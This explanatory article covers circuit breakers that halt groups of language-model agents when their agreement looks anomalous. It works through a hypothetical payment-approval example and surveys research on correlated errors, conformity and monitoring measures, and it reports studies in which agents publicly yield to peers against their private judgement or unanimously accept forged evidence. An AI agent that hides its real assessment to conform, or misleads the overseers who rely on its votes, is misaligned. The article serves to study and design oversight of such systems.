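# Circuit breakers for groups of AI agents: halting action when their agreement looks anomalous

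## What is a circuit breaker for a group of AI agents?

A circuit breaker for a group of AI agents is a mechanism that automatically halts the group's action when a monitored quantity crosses a threshold, and keeps it halted until the breaker is reset. Here, the monitored quantity is agreement among the agents. Many systems let agents act as soon as enough of them agree, even if they all share the same mistake. When the breaker trips, the action waits until a person or an independent check has reviewed it, even though the agents have enough votes to proceed.

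### Agents and how they decide together

Each agent runs on a large language model, a program that is trained on text and replies to instructions with text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, defines an agent by its loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out with whatever tools it has, and the outcome goes back to the model, which plans the next step. By this definition, a chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent. A group of agents has a larger loop, the decision loop, in which the agents receive a case, exchange or submit judgements, decide, act and receive the next case. They "agree" only in the sense that their outputs match.

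Groups of agents usually reach a decision in one of three ways. In an independent vote, each agent answers alone and the system counts the answers. In a debate, the agents read one another's answers and revise their own over repeated rounds until enough answers match. In a chain of approvals, one agent prepares an action, which goes ahead if each of the other agents in turn passes it on. Researchers often use "consensus" only for debate. For circuit breakers, it is more useful to define consensus as any agreement strong enough, under the system's own rule, to authorise an action, since all three methods can do this.

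The rule a group uses to decide changes the result. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven rules on six sets of test questions, using three agents running on the same model and varying only the rule. Three rules were debates that ended when more than half, more than two thirds or all of the agents agreed, and four were forms of voting. Voting did 13.2% better on reasoning tasks and debate did 2.8% better on knowledge questions, though almost all of the reasoning gain came from two of the three test sets. *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on questions of Japanese law. With a 30-billion-parameter model, debate scored 88.5% and voting 84.8%. With an 8-billion-parameter model of the same family, voting scored higher, but by not much more than the spread between runs. With another model of that size, both kinds of group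 did worse than a single model answering alone. In both studies the agents discussed the question before voting, so neither tested a fully blind vote.

Systems also differ in when they treat agreement as final. Paxos, a classic method for keeping copies of a record identical across computers, makes a value permanent once a majority of the machines has accepted it. Language-model agents may still change their answers in the next round. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) points out that without further rules, a system cannot tell whether answers match only briefly or have settled on a stable solution, and that current systems often just stop after a fixed number of rounds. Some apparent consensus therefore depends on which round happened to be the last.

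Groups of this kind are still uncommon in business. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026 and found that most had several agents but had not deliberately connected them. The main exception was coding tools, in which one agent hands parts of a job to others.

### A worked example

A hypothetical company leaves its supplier payments, 200 a day, to eight AI agents. For each payment, every agent reads the invoice, the purchase order and the supplier's record and casts a first vote. The agents then see one another's votes and reasons and cast a final vote. If six or more approve, the payment is sent.

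In a normal case, the agents review an invoice for office chairs. Six approve it at first and two reject it because the delivery note is missing. One agent then finds the note in the order file, one of the two objectors changes its vote, and the payment goes out with seven approvals.

Another invoice lists a new bank account for payment. Three agents approve it and five reject it because the account number does not match the supplier's record. One of the three then writes that the supplier has confirmed the change by email. The email is forged, but none of the five opens it, and all five switch to approving. The payment now has eight approvals, more than the chairs had, but it should not go out. This is a false consensus, which is agreement on a wrong conclusion produced by shared errors or, as here, by agents following one another.

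### The five parts

A breaker that would catch the forged email starts with a *measure*, computed by a monitor that is separate from the deciding agents. Here the monitor could count how many agents switch from reject to approve between the two votes. Suppose that over some months the count has nearly always been zero, one or two. Five switches is then anomalous agreement, meaning agreement whose level, speed or manner of forming departs from a measured baseline. Agreement can be anomalous whether or not the agents are right.

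The *threshold* is the value at which the breaker trips, such as four switches. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of agents, illustrates the first two parts, though it measures something else. It converts each agent's output into a list of 3,072 numbers and scores its distance from the agent's own last 20 tasks. A score above 2.0 freezes the agent. The designers calibrated this threshold on 500 recorded runs from pilot missions, which they kept separate from the scenarios in their later experiment.

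The next part is the *stop signal*. It has to reach whatever carries out the action, in this case the payment software, because a message asking the agents to stop would leave the decision with them. *Algorithmic Circuit Breakers* (Ugbomeh, 2026), a guide for engineers, requires the breaker to sit outside the model and every tool call to pass through a gate that applies one of three decisions (allow, pause for approval, or halt).

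When the system receives the signal, it enters its *safe state*, the condition in which it does the least harm. It may still do some work in that state. For example, the payment software can hold only the suspect invoice, all payments to that supplier, or all payments. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes breakers for markets of interacting agents, with similarly graded responses that range from higher transaction costs or rate limits for particular agents to a pause of all non-essential activity.

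The last part is the *reset*, the procedure that allows the halted system to act again. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a halt automatically sends the anomaly for analysis, and full operation resumes once the analysis has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. For the forged email, the reset might be a clerk phoning the supplier on a number already on file.

The breaker can go wrong in two ways. Suppose that another supplier really has changed banks. Five agents reject the invoice, then approve it after reading a signed confirmation that has turned up in the file. The count is again five, so the breaker trips even though nothing is wrong. This is a false halt, which industrial engineers call a spurious trip. It delays the payment and takes up somebody's time. Now suppose that a fraudster has altered the supplier's record itself. All eight agents find that the account number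 matches and approve at the first vote. Nobody switches, so the count is zero and the money goes to the fraudster. This is a missed halt, where the breaker fails to trip when something is wrong. Raising the threshold from four to six would prevent the false halt, but it would also let the forged email through. No threshold on this measure would catch the altered record, because the agents agreed from the start.

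### Where the name comes from

An electrical circuit breaker cuts the current when more flows than the wiring can safely carry. Thomas Edison described an early form in an 1879 patent application. A fuse does the same job but needs replacing after one use, whereas a person can reset a breaker, and some breakers reset themselves.

Programmers borrowed the idea for services that call one another over a network. Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with popularizing the pattern. If a remote service hangs, every program that calls it waits, the waiting calls use up memory and connections, and the failure spreads. The software breaker therefore sits between caller and service and counts failures. In Fowler's example, a successful call resets the count to zero, and the fifth failure in a row trips the breaker. After that, callers immediately get an error,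 and no call reaches the service.

The pattern has three states: closed, open and half-open. The names come from electrical circuits, where a closed circuit carries current, so a closed breaker lets action through and an open one blocks it. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes how the breaker moves between states. While closed, it lets requests pass and counts recent failures. If too many occur within a set period, the breaker opens, every request fails immediately, and a timer starts. When the timer runs out, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a limited number of requests through as a trial. A set number of successes in a row closes it, and a single failure opens it again. An administrator can also force it open or closed.

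Most of this applies to agents, but the automatic trial is hard to carry over. When a remote service responds to a trial request, the response is evidence that it has recovered. But a trial payment to a forger also goes through without an error. If the company put the invoice to the same eight agents again after ten minutes, all eight would probably approve it again. A half-open state for agents makes sense only if someone checks whether the trial decisions were right, for instance by letting a few payments through and having a clerk read each one.

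"Circuit breaker" is also the name of an unrelated method that involves a single model, with no group or vote. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou and colleagues (2024) train a model so that the internal patterns of numbers that lead to harmful text break down before the model completes the text. *RAS* (2026), a paper on measuring how models refuse harmful requests, still uses the term in that sense. A search for "AI circuit breakers" will turn up both methods.

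### Breaker, veto and kill switch

People often speak of these three as if they were one thing. They differ in what sets them off and in what they stop.

A measured quantity sets off a circuit breaker, so nobody has to notice or decide anything at that moment. A veto, by contrast, is one party's right to block an action that the others have approved. It depends on that party's judgement and stops only that action. If the company's finance manager refuses one payment, the next goes ahead as usual. A voting rule can also create vetoes. If all eight agents must approve, each of them has a veto, and Kaesberg and colleagues note that decision by consensus can concentrate power in this way. Under the six-of-eight rule, it takes three rejections to block a payment.

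A kill switch ends the agents' ability to act when a person or software gives the command. For example, the company could cancel the credentials its agents use to reach the bank, which would stop all payments however the agents voted. AG2's *Veronica Core*, an add-on for a framework in which developers build groups of agents, offers both a breaker and a kill switch. The breaker applies to a single agent and leaves the others running. The kill switch is a shared "safe mode" that any component can trigger. It blocks every connected agent at once, including those working normally, and recovery takes two separate steps. Repeated breaker trips can also lead to a full shutdown. In *AgentCity*, more than three automatic freezes within 20 minutes stop the whole mission and call in human adjudicators.

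### What agent breakers trip on today

Most available circuit breakers for agents respond to repeated errors, spending or loops. AG2's breaker counts empty replies and, in the demonstration, opens after three in a row. Ugbomeh lists more triggers, though not agreement among agents: running time, number of tool calls, volume of text processed, forbidden tools, passwords or personal data in a message, signs of planted instructions, and repeated retries. His sample code stops a run after 120 seconds or 25 tool calls.

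The research proposals come a little closer, since they are meant to detect unusual behaviour as well as faults. The freeze in *AgentCity* still compares an agent with its own past behaviour, so eight agents that made their usual sort of remark while accepting a forged email would probably not trigger it. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes measures of the whole group, such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, but these concern the volume of activity and who controls resources. Reid and colleagues treat false consensus as a failure in its own right, and their glossary includes circuit breakers. Yet the controls they select for it (different models in the group, blind first votes, an appointed dissenter and shorter histories) all act before the agents agree, and none halts an action afterwards.

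The invoice with the forged email would have passed nearly every breaker described above. The eight agents replied promptly, stayed within budget, used permitted tools and repeated no failed step. The exception is Ugbomeh's separate advice to always send high-risk actions, including payments, to a person for approval. Following it would have stopped the forgery, but the same person would also have had to review the day's other 199 payments.

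## Why can agreement be a warning sign?

Companies let agents act once enough of them approve because agreement is usually good evidence. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the classic argument for this in 1785. His jury theorem applies when a group chooses between two answers by majority vote, and its members err independently and have the same chance, above one half, of being right. The majority is then right more often than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each member is right 80% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 90% of the time, and in a group of nine 98%.

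The supplier-payment company's rule requires six approvals out of eight, which is stricter than a bare majority. If each agent approved one bad invoice in five, independently of the others, six or more agents would approve a given bad invoice about once in 800 times, and all eight about once in 390,000.

Agreement is even more persuasive when the claim is unusual. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on legal proof, gives the example of two eyewitnesses who independently tell the same strange story. One witness might have made it up, but two liars working separately are unlikely to invent the same one. Their testimonies therefore support each other and can count for more together than the sum of what each counts for alone.

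Both arguments assume that the members judge independently. Eight agents that run on the same model and read the same file are more like witnesses who all read the same newspaper before testifying. Condorcet's theorem also implies that if each member is right less than half the time, as may happen on hard or deceptive cases, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

### The effective number of votes

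A simple formula shows how much correlation costs. Let r be the correlation between any two agents' votes, which is 0 if the votes are unrelated and 1 if the two agents always vote alike. If each vote has variance s², the average of n votes has variance s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent votes has variance s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that the group is worth:

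effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Eight agents at r = 0.5 count as 8/4.5, or about 1.8 independent votes. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. At r = 0.1, the same eight agents count as about 4.7 independent votes.

The formula measures how much the group's average vote varies, so it is only a rough guide to how often the group goes wrong. Two groups with the same r can fail differently. In one, pairs of agents may often share small mistakes, while in the other, the agents may be nearly independent on most days but occasionally all fail together. A circuit breaker is mainly useful for the second kind of group, where the number of agents that agree can be badly misleading.

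### Why more witnesses can lower confidence

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, calculated how a small chance of an error affecting every witness changes the strength of unanimous evidence. In one example, a police line-up, they use rates based on experiments and assume that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also assume that a few line-ups are biased, perhaps because only the suspect fits the description, and that each witness then picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If 1% of line-ups are biased and the suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent before anyone testifies, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring confidence in guilt to 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

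The same calculation works for payments. Suppose half the invoices are valid and each agent judges correctly 80% of the time, except in the 5% of cases where a shared fault makes every agent approve, whether or not the invoice is valid. All n agents then approve a valid invoice with probability 0.95 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.05, and an invalid one with probability 0.95 × 0.2ⁿ + 0.05. Since the two kinds of invoice are equally common, the chance that a unanimously approved invoice is valid is the first number divided by the sum of both.

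For eight agents, the first number is 0.209 and the second is 0.050, so the chance is 0.209/0.259, or 0.81. Other group sizes give:

| Unanimous approvals | Chance that the invoice is valid, if no shared fault is possible | Chance that it is valid, with a 5% risk of shared fault | Chance that the shared fault is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
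| 8 | over 0.9999 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| 20 | over 0.9999 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

Confidence peaks at three agents and then falls towards 0.5, where it started, because agents who are right only 80% of the time should rarely all agree. Without the fault, eight of them would unanimously approve just 17% of valid invoices, and twenty of them about 1%. The fault makes them all approve every time. The longer the run of approvals, the more likely the fault produced it, in which case the approvals carry no information about the invoice.

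A dissenting vote can therefore make the majority more credible. In this example, a single rejection proves that the fault is absent, but only because we assumed that the fault makes every agent approve. Seven approvals out of eight then make the invoice almost certainly valid. If each agent instead has a 95% chance of approving under the fault, confidence in the invoice is still 0.96 after seven approvals, compared with 0.85 after eight. Gunn and colleagues point to an ancient version of this reasoning in the Talmud, where a defendant went free if all the judges of the Sanhedrin found him guilty of a capital crime. With 23 judges and plausible error rates, the probability of guilt in their model also falls as the vote nears unanimity. They caution that the exact curve is unlikely to be right because the judges talked to one another.

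How much of this carries over to a real system depends heavily on the agents' accuracy. If each agent is right 99% of the time, sound agents will usually be unanimous, so confidence falls only from a peak of 0.951 to 0.949 at eight agents. The risk of the shared fault still keeps it from rising above that peak. The starting odds matter too. If 99% of invoices are valid, a unanimously approved invoice is bad 0.11% of the time with three agents and 0.24% of the time with eight, so the risk more than doubles but remains small.

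The effect also depends on the kind of fault. In the example, the fault affects good and bad invoices equally, but a forger causes it on purpose, so it comes mostly with bad invoices. If four out of five faults came with bad invoices, confidence that an invoice was good would fall towards 0.2 as more agents approved it. If the fault only made the agents less accurate, confidence would dip and then recover, because even inaccurate agents are informative in large enough numbers. If there were no chance of a shared fault, every extra approval would raise confidence, as Condorcet's argument implies. Whether unanimity is a warning sign therefore depends largely on how often agents fail together.

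### Errors that models share

Language models can fail together without communicating, because developers train them on overlapping text with similar methods, and the agents in a group often run on the same model. Industrial engineers have long recognized a similar problem, called common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent components at once.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes, using more than 350 models. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since accurate models often agree by both being right. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random.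 On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even after allowing for company and design. Mixing the best models from several firms may therefore not make their errors independent. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer evidence is similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

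An approve-or-reject decision has only one wrong answer, so any two agents that both get it wrong will agree. The risk therefore depends on how often they get the same case wrong. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000, which would be nearly impossible if their errors were independent. On some of these questions, all 37 also chose the same wrong answer. Part of the overlap may come from very hard questions or mistakes in the answer key. But hard cases would also correlate agents' errors in a payment system, and the financial loss would be about the same whether the model or the case caused the errors.

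### Agents that follow one another

Agreement can also spread through discussion, though peer pressure is only one of the reasons models change their answers. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate peer pressure from the other reasons. Five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, independently answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each copy then answered again under three separate conditions: after reconsidering alone, after seeing the other copies' answers, and after seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

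When the agents reconsidered alone, they changed 37% of their answers, leaving 3,277 that were stable without outside influence. After seeing only what the others had answered, they switched 960 of these, or 29%, to a peer's answer. The switches corrected a mistake slightly more often than they introduced one (349 cases versus 295), and the other 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

An agent's accuracy depended mostly on how many of its peers were right. In a further test, the researchers constructed the four peer answers themselves. The agent was right 5.6% of the time when no peer was correct, 14% with one correct peer, 61% with two and 89% with three. A lone agent with the right answer therefore had little chance of persuading the rest. For the group, debate with full reasoning did no better than private reconsideration. Majority votes were right 77.35% of the time under both conditions,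 with 107 questions going from wrong to right and 107 from right to wrong.

Discussion can also raise agreement while lowering accuracy. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran groups of ten copies of a small model (7 to 8 billion parameters) through three rounds. In some groups the agents debated by reading one another's reasoning, and in others each agent revised its answer alone. On 100 hard questions in science, logic and accounting, copies of Qwen2.5-7B agreed with their group's most common answer 90.1% of the time after debate, compared with 81.7% after working alone. But the group's final answer was right 60.7% of the time after debate, compared with 66.7% after working alone.

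This did not always happen. When copies of another model, Ministral-3-8B, debated hard arithmetic, agents that held a correct answer abandoned it 70% of the time, but agreement fell from 55.2% when they worked alone to 42.3%. Peer influence can lower agreement as well as raise it, and a monitor that checks only for too much agreement would miss the damage when agreement falls.

Some evidence suggests that agents can go along with a majority without a corresponding change inside the model. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it works, in agents that had yielded to a unanimous majority. The activations still represented the agents' original premise. Activations are an indirect measure, and reading them as a private opinion would be rash, but the finding suggests that eight matching answers may hide some of the earlier disagreement.

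Small effects can also build up over repeated exchanges. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measured how eight language models, none larger than 9 billion parameters, changed their stated confidence in a claim after reading a peer's view. Many exchanges nudged average confidence in one direction, whereas in classical models of opinion, each person moves towards an average of the views they hear and the group's average can stay fixed. If each exchange adds 0.02 to average confidence, a group that starts at 0.3 will reach near-certainty after 35 exchanges, whether or not the claim is true. In simulations of 10,000 agents that followed the measured patterns, groups based on four of the eight models became confident in false claims, and the pattern of connections between agents made almost no difference. These results are projected from small models, so they show how drift could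 produce a false consensus but not how often it does.

Conformity and shared error need different remedies. If agents vote before they see one another's answers, they can't conform in the first vote, but they can still all make the same mistake separately. In the payment example, blind votes would have stopped the forged email, which had only three approvals before the discussion, but not the altered supplier record, which all eight agents accepted from the start.

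### Early agreement in failed debates

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often conformity accompanies failure. The researchers ran groups of older open models on 7,300 tasks, including finance, medicine, ethics and programming, and the groups got 3,543 wrong. The researchers classified the 3,211 failures that had gone through more than one round of discussion and compared them with 500 successful discussions. After excluding programming tasks and adjusting for the mix of the rest, they found premature consensus, in which agents settle on an answer before checking it properly, in 71% of the failed discussions and 20% of the successful ones.

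This large difference supports the idea that the way agreement forms is informative. It may be somewhat inflated, because the language model that labelled the debates worked from summaries of what had gone wrong in the failed ones, but labelled the successful ones without knowing the outcome. Its labels did match human judgements fairly well. The comparison also does not show that early agreement caused the failures, since hard questions might lead to both.

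*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) reports such failures in groups of agents searching for security flaws in widely used software. Ten reviewing agents unanimously confirmed a nonexistent flaw in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic. The supposed flaw let an attacker learn secrets from how the software responded to malformed messages. Another agent, starting without the earlier discussion, compiled the software and ran three test cases, and the responses that should have differed if the flaw were real were identical. In another project, three agents read the same specification and all got the order of some bytes wrong.

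Unanimous agents have also erred in the opposite direction. Agents working on lcms2, an image-colour library, unanimously dismissed a real flaw because triggering it seemed to require a 174-megabyte file. An agent with a different assignment later found a way to trigger it with 4.8 kilobytes. These anecdotes come from one person's projects, and he reports them because they were instructive. They show that agents can be unanimously wrong about important matters, but not how often, because there is no count of the unanimous verdicts that turned out to be right.

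### Most agreement is correct

One objection to halting on unanimity is that agents usually agree because the answer is clear. Hao and colleagues found that their five agents initially gave the same answer to 3,852 of 4,900 questions. Their totals imply that roughly 85% of those unanimous answers were right, whereas on the disputed questions an individual agent's first answer was right only 37% of the time. A breaker that tripped on every unanimous vote would have halted 79% of decisions, and most of those halts would have stopped correct answers. It would also have let through the disputed questions, where the agents did worst. The proportions will differ for other tasks, such as medical questions, but such a rule would make sense only if agreement made an answer less likely to be right.

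In the experiments by Pitre and colleagues, excluding programming tasks, discussion usually preserved the first majority answer, even when it was wrong. A correct first majority survived to the end about nine times in ten, and a wrong one about two times in three.

The objection becomes stronger as errors become rarer. Pitre and colleagues report premature consensus in 71% of failures and 20% of successes. At those rates, if a system gets 5% of its decisions wrong, only about one in six decisions with that warning sign would be wrong. Unanimity would be a worse signal. In the earlier example with 99% valid invoices, halting every payment that all eight agents approved would delay about 400 good payments for each bad one it stopped. Gunn and colleagues acknowledge this problem, remarking that a casino could not stay in business if it threw out every gambler on a winning streak.

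Yet the totals in the GPT-4o study also imply that about half of the group's wrong first answers came from unanimous votes, so a system that sends only split votes to a person would miss them. To catch some of these errors without halting nearly everything, a breaker needs to distinguish expected agreement from unexpected agreement. For example, it is unremarkable if eight agents all approve a repeat order of office chairs. But if the same agents nearly always split over changes to a supplier's bank account, their unanimous approval of such a change would be a reason to phone the supplier.

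## How can anomalous agreement be measured?

To measure agreement, a monitor can simply count votes that the system already records. Other measures take more resources because they need extra calls to the models or access to their internal workings.

### Counting the votes

The simplest measure is the vote share, which is the number of votes for the leading answer divided by the number of votes cast. Entropy measures how widely the votes spread over all the answers. If p is the share of votes for one answer, then

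entropy = −Σ p ln p

where the sum covers every answer that received a vote. For an 8–0 vote, the vote share is 1 and the entropy is 0. For a 6–2 vote, the vote share is 0.75 and the entropy is −(0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25), or 0.56. An even split of 4–4 gives 0.69, the highest value possible with two answers. With only two answers, entropy adds nothing to the vote share, because each determines the other. With three or more it can: a 6–1–1 vote has the same share as a 6–2 vote, but its entropy is 0.74.

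Both measures can be computed from the votes alone, but they give all unanimous votes the same score, whether the agents approved a routine order or a forgery.

Agents may also agree often simply because one answer is much more common than the others. Fleiss's kappa, a statistic that Joseph Fleiss introduced in 1971, corrects for this across a batch of cases:

kappa = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the share of pairs of agents that gave the same answer, averaged over the cases. In a 6–2 vote, for example, 16 of the 28 pairs match, a share of 0.57. C is the agreement expected by chance, found by squaring each answer's share of all the votes in the batch and adding the squares.

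Suppose that pairs of payment agents agree 95% of the time over a month. If 97% of all votes are approvals, the agreement expected by chance (C) is 0.94 and kappa is only 0.14. If approvals and rejections are equally common, C is 0.5 and kappa is 0.90.

Kappa describes a group over time, so a monitor could use it to detect that agents agree more than they did last month, but not to flag a single payment. It is also undefined in an important extreme case, when every agent approves every payment in the batch, because A and C are then both 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. A high kappa may come from accuracy, shared error or copying. Telling these apart requires cases with known answers, which can also be used to estimate the effective number of votes. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) did this for groups of three copies of a model and found that, as debate went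 on, the three agents became worth roughly one independent opinion.

### Following the vote from round to round

If the agents vote more than once, the system's log also records how they reached agreement. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, define several measures that use this record:

- *Average agreement* is the leading answer's vote share, averaged over all rounds.
- *Changes of leader* is the number of times that the leading answer differs from the one in the round before.
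- *Minority persistence* is the share of rounds in which a losing answer still had at least one supporter. If there are several losing answers, the one that lasted longest counts.

The hypothetical company's invoices show what these measures can and cannot separate:

| Invoice | Approvals, first and final vote | Final vote share | Average agreement | Changes of leader | Minority persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
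| Office chairs | 6, then 7 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0 | 1 |
| New account, forged email | 3, then 8 | 1 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.5 |
| New account, genuine confirmation | 3, then 8 | 1 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Altered supplier record | 8, then 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The chairs and the forged email have the same average agreement, but the leader changes only with the forged email. No measure in the table separates the forged email from the genuine confirmation, because the votes moved the same way in both. The altered record looks like an especially easy case.

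Wang and colleagues tested such measures on a system that answers medical questions. The system draws eight answers from one small model, Qwen3-8B. If the answers differ, it searches a medical library for evidence on the disputed points and asks again, until all eight agree or eight rounds have passed. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the first-round answers were unanimous for 59% of questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers (100 of 746) were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, the first-round answers were unanimous for 29% of questions, and 79.0% of those were wrong.

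The researchers then combined 34 features of the log into one "process score" and used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores better than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

On MedQA, the process score reached 0.696, so it would rank a wrong answer above a right one about three times in ten. The final vote share scored 0.512, close to guessing, because the system normally stops only when the share reaches 1. Most of the useful information was already in the first vote, whose entropy alone scored 0.681. The process score's gain over first-round entropy was similarly small on the other two main test sets, from 0.703 to 0.704 on one and from 0.641 to 0.659 on the other. The gain was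 larger with another model, Llama-3.1-8B, which went from 0.790 to 0.825 on MedQA.

Halting on fast agreement would have worked poorly here, because correct consensus tended to start near-unanimous, while wrong consensus tended to start from disagreement and form slowly. The error rate was 13.4% for questions settled in the first round and 58.2% for those settled in the fourth. A breaker that tripped on immediate agreement would have halted 646 correct MedQA answers to stop 100 wrong ones, and it would have let through the slower decisions, which were wrong more often.

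Slow agreement probably did not cause most of these errors. The measures of how the vote developed correlated closely with signs of difficulty, such as how much evidence the system had to retrieve, so they may mainly identify hard questions. The instructions for later rounds also tell the model to answer "towards lower entropy", which pushes it to converge whether or not the evidence has settled the question.

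This is consistent with the finding by Pitre and colleagues that premature consensus was common in failed debates, because the number of rounds does not measure whether the agents checked the answer properly. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), which proposes a rule for ending debates early, lists fast agreement on a confident mistake and slow drift towards one as expected failures. Speed is therefore more useful when the monitor compares it with the usual speed for the same kind of case.

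A change in the majority answer is also an ambiguous signal. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026), a panel of agents all running on GLM-4.6 debated 200 questions. Debate overturned 6 of 152 correct majorities and corrected 5 of 48 wrong ones. Halting those 11 decisions would have prevented six errors but also blocked five corrections. The other 43 wrong final answers came from groups whose majority was wrong from the start.

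A monitor can learn more by checking what the minority did as well as how long it lasted. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) describes a classifier that uses 22 features of a debate to decide when to overturn the majority. The design treats a majority as suspect if its members endorse one another without adding arguments of their own, while the minority holds its position and brings new evidence. This method would not have helped with the forged email, because all five objectors gave in at once.

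### Comparing private and public votes

A system can record each agent's decision before that agent reads anything from the others, then compare this private vote with the agent's public one. This requires one extra vote per agent. The system also needs the private vote to count switches, as in the payment example.

In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) tested how far agents' private and public votes can diverge. They wrote 480 scenarios about matters such as suspicious bank transfers, hiring and workplace safety. In each, four agents running on the same model chose whether to proceed, block or defer for review. Each agent first decided alone, then read comments, attributed to its peers, that hinted that the group preferred a wrong decision but didn't state any votes. It then made a public decision and estimated what the other agents had privately decided. In a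 separate condition, the agents saw the others' actual private decisions before deciding.

The main measure is the rate of collective failure, which is the share of scenarios where at least three of the four agents were right in private but no more than one was right in public. Results for four of the nine models show how much it varied:

| Model | Right in private | Right in public | Collective failure | Right after seeing the private votes |
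|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 77.6% | 61.2% | 15.4% | 78.2% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80.1% | 57.9% | 22.9% | 80.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 77.0% | 29.2% | 47.3% | 77.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.8% | 59.8% | 13.5% | 56.1% |

A second measure, perceived belief error, is how often an agent misjudged what most of the others had privately decided. It ranged from 56% to 77% across the nine models, so public statements were a poor guide to private votes. When neutral comments replaced the suggestive ones, most models stayed close to their private accuracy, so the content of the comments mattered. The results do not establish whether the agents were responding to social pressure or to a persuasive argument.

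Since the researchers wrote the comments to mislead, the failure rates do not show how often real groups mislead themselves. Measuring collective failure also requires knowing the right answer, which a live monitor does not. The monitor can still check whether the public majority differs from the private one, and it can show the agents their private votes to see whether the new agreement holds. Comparing the majorities, like counting switches, would catch the forged email but not the altered record.

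### Comparing the written reasons

When the votes are unanimous from the start, the remaining evidence in the log is the agents' written justifications. Agents can reach the same answer for incompatible reasons. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) gives the example of three agents that all correctly recommend atropine for a slow heartbeat but give incompatible explanations of how it works.

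One measure splits each agent's explanation into steps and converts each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each step, it then finds the closest match in another agent's explanation. The similarity between two agents is the average closeness of these best matches, taken in both directions. A second language model checks whether matched steps contradict each other, and the contradiction rate is the share of matched pairs that do.

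One round of debate among three copies of a 72-billion-parameter model cut the contradiction rate on open-ended medical questions from 0.144 to 0.054, but the similarity of their explanations also fell, from 0.801 to 0.769. The fall in contradictions is uncertain because the calculation excludes the 14% of questions on which no majority formed after debate. If the answers to all of those questions were full of contradictions, the overall rate would have risen.

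*Unanimously Wrong* applies a related check to unanimous first votes. From each of the eight explanations, a fixed rule extracts the concluding sentences. A small model then estimates the probability that one conclusion follows from another. Since support should run both ways, the score for a pair is the lower of its two probabilities, and the score for the whole vote is the average over all 28 pairs:

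mutual support = average over pairs of min(e_ij, e_ji)

where e_ij is the probability that conclusion j follows from conclusion i. The researchers expected knowledge to produce explanations that support one another and a shared mistake to produce eight different justifications. The effect was weak. Mutual support separated right from wrong unanimous answers with an AUROC of 0.587 on MedQA and 0.613 on a second set. It did add information that the votes lacked: removing the measures of written reasons lowered the combined score on all three main test sets, while removing any other group of features made little difference.

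High similarity between agents' explanations can also be a warning sign. After the forged email, all five agents that switched might cite it in nearly identical words, which would reflect copying. Comparing explanations written before and after the discussion would help distinguish shared knowledge from copied reasons.

An agent's written reasons may not explain its vote. Batra and colleagues made agents that were about to change their answers respond before writing any reasoning. With Qwen3.5-9B, 65.4% of the changes made after reading other agents' messages already appeared in these early answers, compared with 22.3% of those made after reconsidering alone. Much of the reasoning therefore seems to have come after the decision it appeared to support.

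### Challenging the agreement

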